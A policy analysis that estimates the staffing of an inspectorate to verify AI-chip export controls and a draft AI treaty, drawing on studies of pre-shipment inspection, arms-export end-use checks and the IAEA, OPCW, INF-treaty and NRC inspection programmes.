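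Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies join such a scheme and the agency examines each one every four years for ten person-days. That would take 2,500 person-days a year, or 25 inspectors with 100 field days each. The labour saved depends on how many inspections the agency would otherwise have made. BIS makes fewer than 2,000 end-use checks a year for everything it controls, so a scheme of this size could easily take more labour than it saved.

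It also isn't clear that trusted traders are more trustworthy than other traders. In October 2024, a law gave Congress's auditors a year to assess whether CTPAT, a trusted-trader scheme then more than 20 years old, is effective (U.S. Code, *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries*). The assessment had to include an analysis of five years of security incidents.

Super Micro, an established American server manufacturer, would be an obvious candidate for trusted-trader status, yet prosecutors accuse one of its co-founders of smuggling. A trusted-trader scheme for AI chips should therefore keep some random, unannounced inspections of its members.

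### Hiring private inspectors

Many developing countries have hired foreign companies to inspect their imports. The system, called pre-shipment inspection, began in Indonesia in 1985, and 50 countries had tried it by the end of 2000. An inspector examines the goods before they leave the country of origin, works out their value and tariff category, and reports to the importing government. That government's customs officers still collect the duty, but their superiors can compare the amount collected with the inspector's report.

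Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, measured the effect with data from 104 developing countries between 1980 and 2000, including 19 with figures from both before and after inspections began. Revenue from import duties rose by 15 to 30 percent in the first five years, and the increase was 2.6 times the cost of the programme.

Governments might have introduced inspections along with other reforms, which could explain some of the increase. Yang checked for this and found that tariff rates and revenue from other taxes hardly changed when the inspections began. The increase was also at least as large when he looked only at periods in which the national leader, finance minister and head of customs had all stayed the same. Importers undervalued and misclassified their goods less, as one would expect if the inspections caused the improvement. Duties rose even more after the fifth year, but other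 policies had more time to change by then, so it is less certain that the inspections caused that rise.

The inspection companies usually charged about 1 percent of the value of the goods, with a minimum of around $250 per shipment. Their fees came to roughly $500 million a year in the 1990s. At an assumed $100,000 per employee, this would pay for 5,000 people. About 37 programmes were running at a time in the later 1990s, so that would be about 135 people per programme.

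In most countries the government paid the fee, so the inspectors didn't depend on importers for their income, unlike the auditors in Gujarat before its reform. The study is encouraging for proposals to use private auditors for chips, but its results don't establish how well those auditors would detect diversion, because a smuggler may move a server months after an inspector has approved it, while undervalued goods are there to examine during the inspection.

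### When the Philippines lowered its threshold

Yang's other study shows how a stricter rule can fail. In 1989 the Philippines required pre-shipment inspection for imports from nine Asian countries and territories, but exempted shipments worth less than $5,000. Importers avoided inspection by splitting orders into small batches or declaring a false value. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November, without warning.

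Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire*, compared these imports with those from all other countries, which didn't need inspection at the time. The new limit stopped importers from using small shipments to avoid inspection, but more goods began to arrive through export processing zones, where approved manufacturers can import materials duty-free. Shipments to these zones were exempt from the inspections.

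| Share of imports by value | Nine inspected sources, before | Nine inspected sources, after | Other countries, before | Other countries, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shipments worth $500 to $5,000 | 5.1 percent | 3.7 percent | 1.9 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Shipments to export processing zones | 4.9 percent | 9.1 percent | 5.2 percent | 5.7 percent |

Yang's main estimate is that lowering the limit moved 1.7 percent of the imports out of the small-shipment category and another 2.7 percent into the zones. He couldn't rule out that total avoidance had stayed the same. Some of the avoidance may have become legal, since a manufacturer could move into a zone and import its materials duty-free.

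The government lost a net $36.8 million or so over 15 months. It gained $24.6 million, mostly in duties on small shipments, but spent $28 million on the extra inspections and lost $33.3 million in duties on goods that went through the zones. Many of the inspections could never have recovered their cost. Each cost at least $225, which, at the average tariff of 17.8 percent, is more than the entire duty on a shipment worth less than about $1,260.

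Yang explains the shift with a simple model. Let P be the importer's gain if all the goods avoid duty, and s the share that do. Each method of smuggling has a fixed cost F, such as setting up a company in a zone, and a cost g·s² that grows as the importer smuggles more. The profit is

**P·s − g·s² − F**

which is highest when s = P/(2g). Suppose P is $6 million. Splitting shipments has no fixed cost and a g of $6 million, while using a zone has a fixed cost of $1 million and a g of $5 million. (The numbers are invented.) The importer will split shipments, smuggle half of the goods and make $1.5 million, compared with $0.8 million from using a zone. If stricter enforcement raises g for splitting to $20 million, the profit from splitting falls to $0.45 million. The importer switches to the zone and now smuggles 60 percent.

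Importers with more money at stake are more likely to find such a switch worthwhile. In the Philippine data, the shift was larger for products with high tariffs or large import volumes. Chip smugglers can make a lot of money from a single order, so they can probably afford the fixed cost of a new method too.

Any limit in a chip rule has the same weakness. If BIS lowered the limit in its remote access rule, a cloud company that had kept just below the old limit might claim the exemption for recommender systems instead. BIS should therefore check the exempt categories when it tightens a limit. It could start without site visits by tracking whether use of an exemption rises after a change, much as Yang used ordinary shipping records to find the shift to the zones.

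The results from the Philippines are consistent with the cross-country study. The Philippine programme covered less than half of the country's imports during those years, while programmes elsewhere typically covered 80 to 90 percent, so importers in the Philippines had plenty of ways to avoid inspection. In March 1992 the Philippines extended inspections to imports from all countries, which left fewer ways around them.

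Raising a threshold also has drawbacks. The United States used to exempt goods worth less than $800 from duty, and customs gave these parcels less scrutiny because there were so many of them and it had too little data and staff, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Unsafe and Unregulated Chinese Consumer Goods* (2024). The commission recommended ending the exemption for goods sold through online marketplaces.

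### Checks on arms exports

The US State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks foreign buyers of American weapons and military equipment. Its checks, like the end-use checks at BIS, can take place before or after shipment. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarise the results for fiscal 2024 and for 2025.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks started | 292 | more than 390 |
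| Countries | 70 | 82 |
| Checks closed | 341 | more than 350 |
| Share unfavourable | 36 percent | 27 percent |
| Buyer or other party refused to cooperate | 32 cases | 55 cases |
| Unable to confirm the order or receipt of the goods | 10 cases | 20 cases |
| Unable to confirm that the foreign party existed | 1 case | 9 cases |

There seems to be no public figure for the programme's staff. BIS's officers abroad each do somewhere between 65 and 135 checks per year, and at that pace 390 checks would take three to six people. The desk work may take more people. In fiscal 2025, State Department staff reviewed 173,514 matches between licence applications and a watch list of about 295,000 names, up from 102,907 the year before. That was roughly 440 matches for every check the department started. At an assumed five minutes per match, the reviews would take about nine people working full time.

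The State Department's unfavourable rate is higher than the share of violations that BIS finds, but the department counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, while BIS would usually call that check unverified. In fiscal 2024, only four cases involved an unauthorised transfer, and another 22 involved a party that wasn't on the licence. Together they made up about 8 percent of the closed checks, close to the 6 percent in BIS's checks related to Russia.

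The drop from 36 to 27 percent could mean that buyers are behaving better or that the department chose less suspicious buyers to check. The rate has changed a lot before. In fiscal 2019, more than 40 percent of the checks found inconsistencies or couldn't verify what the application said, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export End-Use Checks Continue to Find Problems*.

Like BIS, the State Department has had trouble following up. It is responsible for investigating foreign governments that misuse American weapons, and GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) recommends that it improve its investigations and its reports to Congress.

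Even less is known about staffing under CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. There seems to be no reliable public count of the people involved. Member countries used their own officials for licensing and enforcement, so the size of the committee's small Paris office would be a poor guide to the total number of staff, or to how many the central division in the draft AI treaty would need.

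### How chips differ from other cargo

Checking every item proved impractical for shipping containers, but it may be feasible for AI servers. Containers entering the United States carry about $104,000 of goods on average, based on GAO's daily totals for fiscal 2024. A server with eight AI chips costs about $300,000, so an agency can justify spending much more time on each one. A million chips would fit in 125,000 such servers, about a fifth of the number of sea containers that CBP images each year. If opening a server, reading the serial numbers and sealing it took two hours, inspecting all of them before export would take about 150 people. This illustrative estimate leaves out travel between factories.

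A 1 percent fee, like the one for pre-shipment inspection, would easily cover this cost. On a million chips a year at $30,000 each, it would raise $300 million, enough to pay for about 620 people at the cost per head in BIS's 2027 budget request.

Inspection is also easier because most AI servers come from a few companies, whose products an inspector could learn to recognise in weeks. Customs officers, by contrast, have to deal with goods from hundreds of ports and judge whether a box of clothing is worth what the importer claims. Unlike most cargo, servers also have serial numbers, which let a second inspector abroad confirm that a server is the one that left the factory, provided that nobody has faked the label.

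However, inspecting every server at the factory would probably not have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the diversion came later. Customs officers looking for bombs or unpaid duties can mostly forget about a container once it has left the port, but an AI chip can be useful to a smuggler or a forbidden training project for years afterward.

This makes the work accumulate. If exporters ship a million chips a year and each stays in use for five years, the agency eventually has to track five million. Detecting the loss of 1,000 chips would take about 3,000 random checks in the first year but 15,000 by the fifth, even if exports didn't grow. Customs services can largely set their staffing by the number of shipments because their work doesn't accumulate this way. An agency tracking chips that did the same would fall further behind every year until the oldest chips went out of use.

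## What do nuclear and weapons inspectorates show?

Nuclear inspectors' workload also accumulates, because uranium and plutonium last much longer than any chip. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported for 2024 that the amount of material and the number of facilities it has to check were still growing. Three other inspectorates also resemble what an AI treaty might need. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks chemical plants, an American team watched the gate of a Soviet missile factory from 1988 to 2001, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country.

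### 275 inspectors and 600 people behind them

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has roughly 870 people in its safeguards department, and about 275 of them are inspectors who regularly go on visits, according to the agency's *Safeguards*. In 2023 the IAEA made 3,136 visits and spent 14,302 days in the field. That is about 11 visits and 52 field days per inspector, assuming the agency counts each inspector's days separately. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* puts the number of inspectors at 350, which would lower the average to about 41 field days.

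The staffing estimates for AI inspectors assumed that each would spend 100 days a year in the field, which now looks optimistic. At 52 days each, the example agency that visits 500 data centres four times a year would need about 460 field inspectors instead of 240. Nuclear inspectors may spend more time at their desks than AI inspectors would, but counting on that would be unwise.

The example also included too few staff to support the inspectors, at least by nuclear standards. It had about 0.8 analysts, laboratory specialists and supervisors per inspector, while the IAEA has about 2.2 other staff per inspector. At the IAEA's ratio, even 240 inspectors would bring the total staff to about 760 instead of 428.

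According to the IAEA, its safeguards department had a regular budget of €152 million in 2022, plus €26 million in extra contributions. That is about €60,000 for each of the year's 2,975 visits. The proposal for private chip auditors assumed about $3,000 per visit. The comparison is unfair because the IAEA's money also pays for laboratories, satellite images and 1,400 cameras, but an AI inspectorate would need some equivalent of these too.

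Remote monitoring hasn't reduced the agency's travel so far. The agency monitored 137 facilities remotely in 2018 and 159 in 2022, yet its field days rose from 13,612 to 14,066. Field days might have risen more without remote monitoring, because inspectors no longer have to collect data from those sites in person. Software that reviews camera footage now also saves inspectors time, and the agency has approved it for seven facilities in Canada.

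The equipment is very reliable by ordinary standards. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) puts its availability above 99.9 percent, which allows up to one failure per 1,000 uses. But the estimate that 190 people could monitor 100 data centres remotely assumed that only one check in 100,000 would fail. If one in 1,000 failed, the call-outs alone would take about 9,900 people. The rates may not be comparable, because recording with a camera is different from checking a computing job. Still, the taps used under an AI treaty would have to work much better than nuclear cameras do, or the agency would need an easy way to dismiss most faults.

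### Chemical plants

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015) reported that the OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year, and that more than 80 countries had plants it could inspect under the chemical weapons treaty. After the pandemic, it planned only 200 a year for 2024 and 2025.

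Two or so inspections per inspector understates the workload, because inspectors work in teams. If each inspection took four people (an assumed number), an inspector would go on eight to ten a year. Inspectors also visit military sites. The OPCW must also keep people ready for challenge inspections, which one member state can demand of another, and for investigations of alleged chemical attacks, according to OPCW's *Inspectorate Division*.

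An AI inspectorate would need a similar reserve to send a team to a suspicious data centre at short notice. The workload formula omits this reserve because it counts only planned visits.

### Thirty people at one gate

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let the United States and the Soviet Union each keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union had assembled missiles the treaty banned, and the Soviets went to a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. The Americans stayed for 13 years to check that no banned missile left the factory.

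The estimate for chip packaging plants assumed five to ten guards per plant. With 30 at each, guarding 8 to 28 plants would take 240 to 840 people instead of 40 to 280. That is probably too many, because 30 was the most the treaty allowed and the Votkinsk team included linguists and other staff as well as gate monitors. The first team had 19 members, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. But a foreign inspection post clearly needs more people than the guards who fill its shifts.

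U.S. government teams staffed the post for the first six weeks, rotating every 15 days, and then employees of a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, began to arrive. So the United States was willing to delegate some of the work to a company even under a nuclear missile treaty, though the company had no stake in the Soviet factory.

### Inspectors who live near the plant

The NRC has at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites. They visit the control room, read the operators' logs, watch tests of important equipment and listen to employees who have safety concerns. They sometimes come in at night or on weekends, but two people can't be there all the time. At two per site, 100 data centres would need 200 resident inspectors, compared with 1,000 to keep two on duty at every site around the clock.

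Resident inspectors share the work with specialists who visit from regional offices. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, puts the required inspections at 2,012 hours a year, or about 250 person-days, for a typical site with two reactors. The example of quarterly visits to verify workloads allowed 120 person-days per data centre.

In March 2026 the commission voted for changes that, together with others it had made or proposed, would cut those hours by 38 percent, to about 1,250 hours, or 156 person-days. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* justifies the cut by the industry's improved safety record and says the two resident inspectors will stay. Two people work about 440 days a year between them, so stationing inspectors at a site takes a lot of staff time even if the rules require few inspections.

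The table puts the four together. The IAEA's figures come from different years between 2022 and 2024, and the ratios are simple divisions.

| Inspectorate | Inspectors | Sites | Visits per year | Sites per inspector | Visits per inspector per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IAEA | about 275 | over 1,300 | 3,136 | 4.7 | 11 |
| OPCW, industry only | about 100 | up to 241 visited in a year | 200 to 241 | 2 to 2.4 visited | 2 to 2.4 |
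| Votkinsk | up to 30 | 1 | Permanent presence | 0.03 | Does not apply |
| NRC residents | about 150 | Two or more inspectors at each plant | Permanent presence | 0.5 at most | Does not apply |

An IAEA inspector covers at least nine times as many sites as an NRC resident and about 140 times as many as a member of the Votkinsk team. Whether inspectors visit sites or are permanently stationed at them therefore affects an AI inspectorate's headcount far more than any plausible improvement in how fast they work.

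### Whose inspectors?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied who carries out inspections under 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015, which contain 99 mechanisms for checking compliance. In bilateral treaties, 95 percent of the mechanisms rely on the countries' own inspectors and 4.9 percent on an institution's. In multilateral treaties, 47.4 percent rely on an institution's inspectors. The last two percentages would fit 2 of 41 mechanisms and 27 of 57, so the samples are probably small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

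Mutual inspections become harder to staff as more countries take part. Two countries make one pair, while 20 make 190, and few governments could staff inspections of 19 others. An international institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated than a single government's.

Institutions use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other. The data record what treaties provide for, not how many violations were caught, so they don't show that remote monitoring works better for institutions. A permanent institution can also spread the cost of equipment over many sites and years, which a pair of countries may be unable to do.

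A deal between only the United States and China would probably follow the two-party pattern, in which each side needs escorts for the other side's inspectors as well as inspectors of its own. Under the missile treaty, American teams had to receive Soviet inspectors at 26 sites in the United States and Western Europe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit*.

For a wider treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new institution that relies mainly on continuous monitoring and sends inspectors when something looks wrong. They want unusual computing activity to trigger some inspections automatically, because governments tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspect has a powerful ally.

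No trigger or headcount helps if inspectors can't get in. The IAEA stopped all its field work in Iran in February 2026 because of the war there. The IAEA (2026) told its board that by June it had managed one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant.

### How long they took to build

American inspectors reached Votkinsk about seven months after the two leaders signed the treaty and one month after it took effect. The US On-Site Inspection Agency had only about 40 people of its own at first, but its teams carried out or received more than 230 inspections in the first year, according to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The agency borrowed staff to do this. The Los Angeles Times reported that 300 government employees were preparing for the work, at a cost of $82.9 million in 1988. They practised with mock inspections before the treaty took effect, according to *A Brief History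 of the On-Site Inspection Agency*.

The X-ray machine for railcars leaving Votkinsk became operational only at the end of March 1990, 21 months after the first inspectors arrived, because the two governments had to agree on how to use it. According to The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015), a railcar carrying a long-range missile left the factory earlier that month, during the dispute. Network taps in data centres could easily cause the same kind of dispute, since both sides would worry about what else the taps record.

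The other bodies grew more slowly. American regulators tried the first resident inspector in 1974, according to NRC's *Celebrating 50 Years of the Resident Inspector Program*, but launched the full programme only in 1978. The OPCW had made 3,000 industry inspections by August 2015, 18 years after its treaty took effect, an average of about 165 a year. It must therefore have made far fewer than its later 241 a year for several years.

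Training also limits how fast an inspectorate can grow. New IAEA inspectors take a six-month course, and 11 people finished it in the year to June 2025. With two such classes a year, it would take 11 years to train 240 inspectors, even if nobody left. A new agency would have to run much bigger classes, and it would need data centres willing to let trainees practise in them.

An AI inspectorate could probably find guards, interpreters and people to count chips as quickly as the United States staffed its missile inspections in 1988. The American military already had Russian linguists and missile specialists to lend. Governments have no similar pool of machine learning engineers, so workload verification would start later or depend on outsiders.

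### Limits on how long inspectors stay

The OPCW doesn't let its inspectors stay longer than seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already drives away expertise. With 100 inspectors, the cap forces it to replace at least 14 a year. If each newcomer needs two years, including training, to become fully useful, a seven-year limit leaves five years of fully useful work, and an agency that wants 100 experienced inspectors has to employ 140. With a ten-year limit, it would need 125.

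The NRC's limit applies to time at one plant rather than to a whole career, and is meant to stop inspectors from growing too close to the people they inspect. In September 2025 the commission raised it from seven years to ten because it was having trouble filling the posts, according to *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025). Residents normally live near their plant, so the old limit meant moving house at least every seven years, as Hanson (2025) pointed out in *Commissioner Hanson’s Comments on SECY-25-0042*. The commission also decided to let residents telework for up to three years at the end of a posting and to accept applicants with backgrounds other than engineering.

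The longer limit may not help much if residents leave early anyway. If everyone stayed exactly seven years, the average resident at any moment would have been at the plant for 3.5 years. The actual average for ordinary residents was 3.0 years in 2012, so the limit could well have mattered then. But in November 1997 it was only 1.4 years, which the NRC (1997) attributed partly to unusually high attrition.

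It would make sense for an AI inspectorate to move staff between sites while letting them stay in the agency. Those who have learned how chip factories report their scrap would be especially hard to replace.

### Does the comparison hold for chips?

A nuclear inspector can take samples from a building and have a laboratory test them for traces of undeclared material. The IAEA collected 600 of these environmental samples in 2023. An operator who deletes a forbidden AI training run may leave nothing on the premises to find, so AI inspectors would depend much more on records made while the chips were running.

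Andersson Sundén and colleagues also stress that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This is true, but the older inspectorates also inspect many civilian sites. Nuclear inspectors spend much of their time at ordinary power plants, and 130 of the 200 industry inspections that the OPCW planned for 2025 were for plants making chemicals outside its lists of the most worrying ones. The real difference is that these inspectors mostly check whether material is missing or a plant is making something it shouldn't. That is close to counting chips, but deciding whether a training run is dangerous is a different kind of job, and the older inspectorates offer little guidance on how many people it takes.

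Speed is a more serious problem. The chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely work, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The IAEA took from 2019 to 2024 to develop and finalise a procedure for making its inspection plans for different countries more consistent. At that pace, an AI inspectorate would finish its rules two to ten generations of technology too late. It would need permanent staff to rewrite procedures, drawn from the same small pool as the engineers who apply them.

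Inspectors can use features of AI chips other than radiation. The chips are expensive, come from few factories and need a lot of power. Inspectors can also check them by serial number, whereas the IAEA has to use statistics to work out whether powder or gas is missing from a nuclear fuel plant. These features are useful for inspecting large data centres and new chips, but much less so for old chips spread over small sites.

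AI inspectors may also have less time to catch a violation than nuclear inspectors do. The IAEA classes a country's route to a bomb as "near term" if it would take two years or less, and it checks shorter routes more often. A site with 1,000 H100s could reach the draft AI treaty's training limit in about 12 days.
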